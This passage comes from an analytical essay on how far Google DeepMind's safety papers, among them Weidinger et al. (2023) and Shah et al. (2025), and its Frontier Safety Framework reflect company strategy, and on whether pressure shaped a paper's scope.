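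Pressure may therefore have influenced the paper's scope, but the public record does not establish that it did. A direct account from someone involved in the decision would be stronger evidence than the timing of Google's other announcements. Samuel Albanie, a core contributor, did not give such an account when he was interviewed soon after publication. He mentioned no instruction to leave anything out, but an employee speaking publicly might not disclose one.

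### How far the papers speak for the company

A company has no single mind to change, which is a problem for all four explanations. Authorship of a paper is weak evidence of the company's view, because someone may sign it after writing a chapter, supervising the work or running an experiment, and may disagree with parts of the result. Manyika, for example, was one of 57 people credited on the 2024 paper that recommended developers help reduce the social effects of AI assistants. Ten months later, he helped announce that Google had dropped its list of forbidden applications. Neither signature alone would be a reliable guide to what he or Google would do next.

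The two main papers also differ in how closely they claim to represent the company. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) propose a framework. Shah and colleagues (2025) describe "our approach to building AGI" and write that Google DeepMind already applies part of it through the Frontier Safety Framework. A company co-founder also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which makes it better evidence of company strategy than the 2023 one. But Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to evolve, so the paper is not a binding commitment.

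Policies are more informative than either, because they set out what staff should do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for dangerous capabilities but none for a model's effect on employment or public trust.
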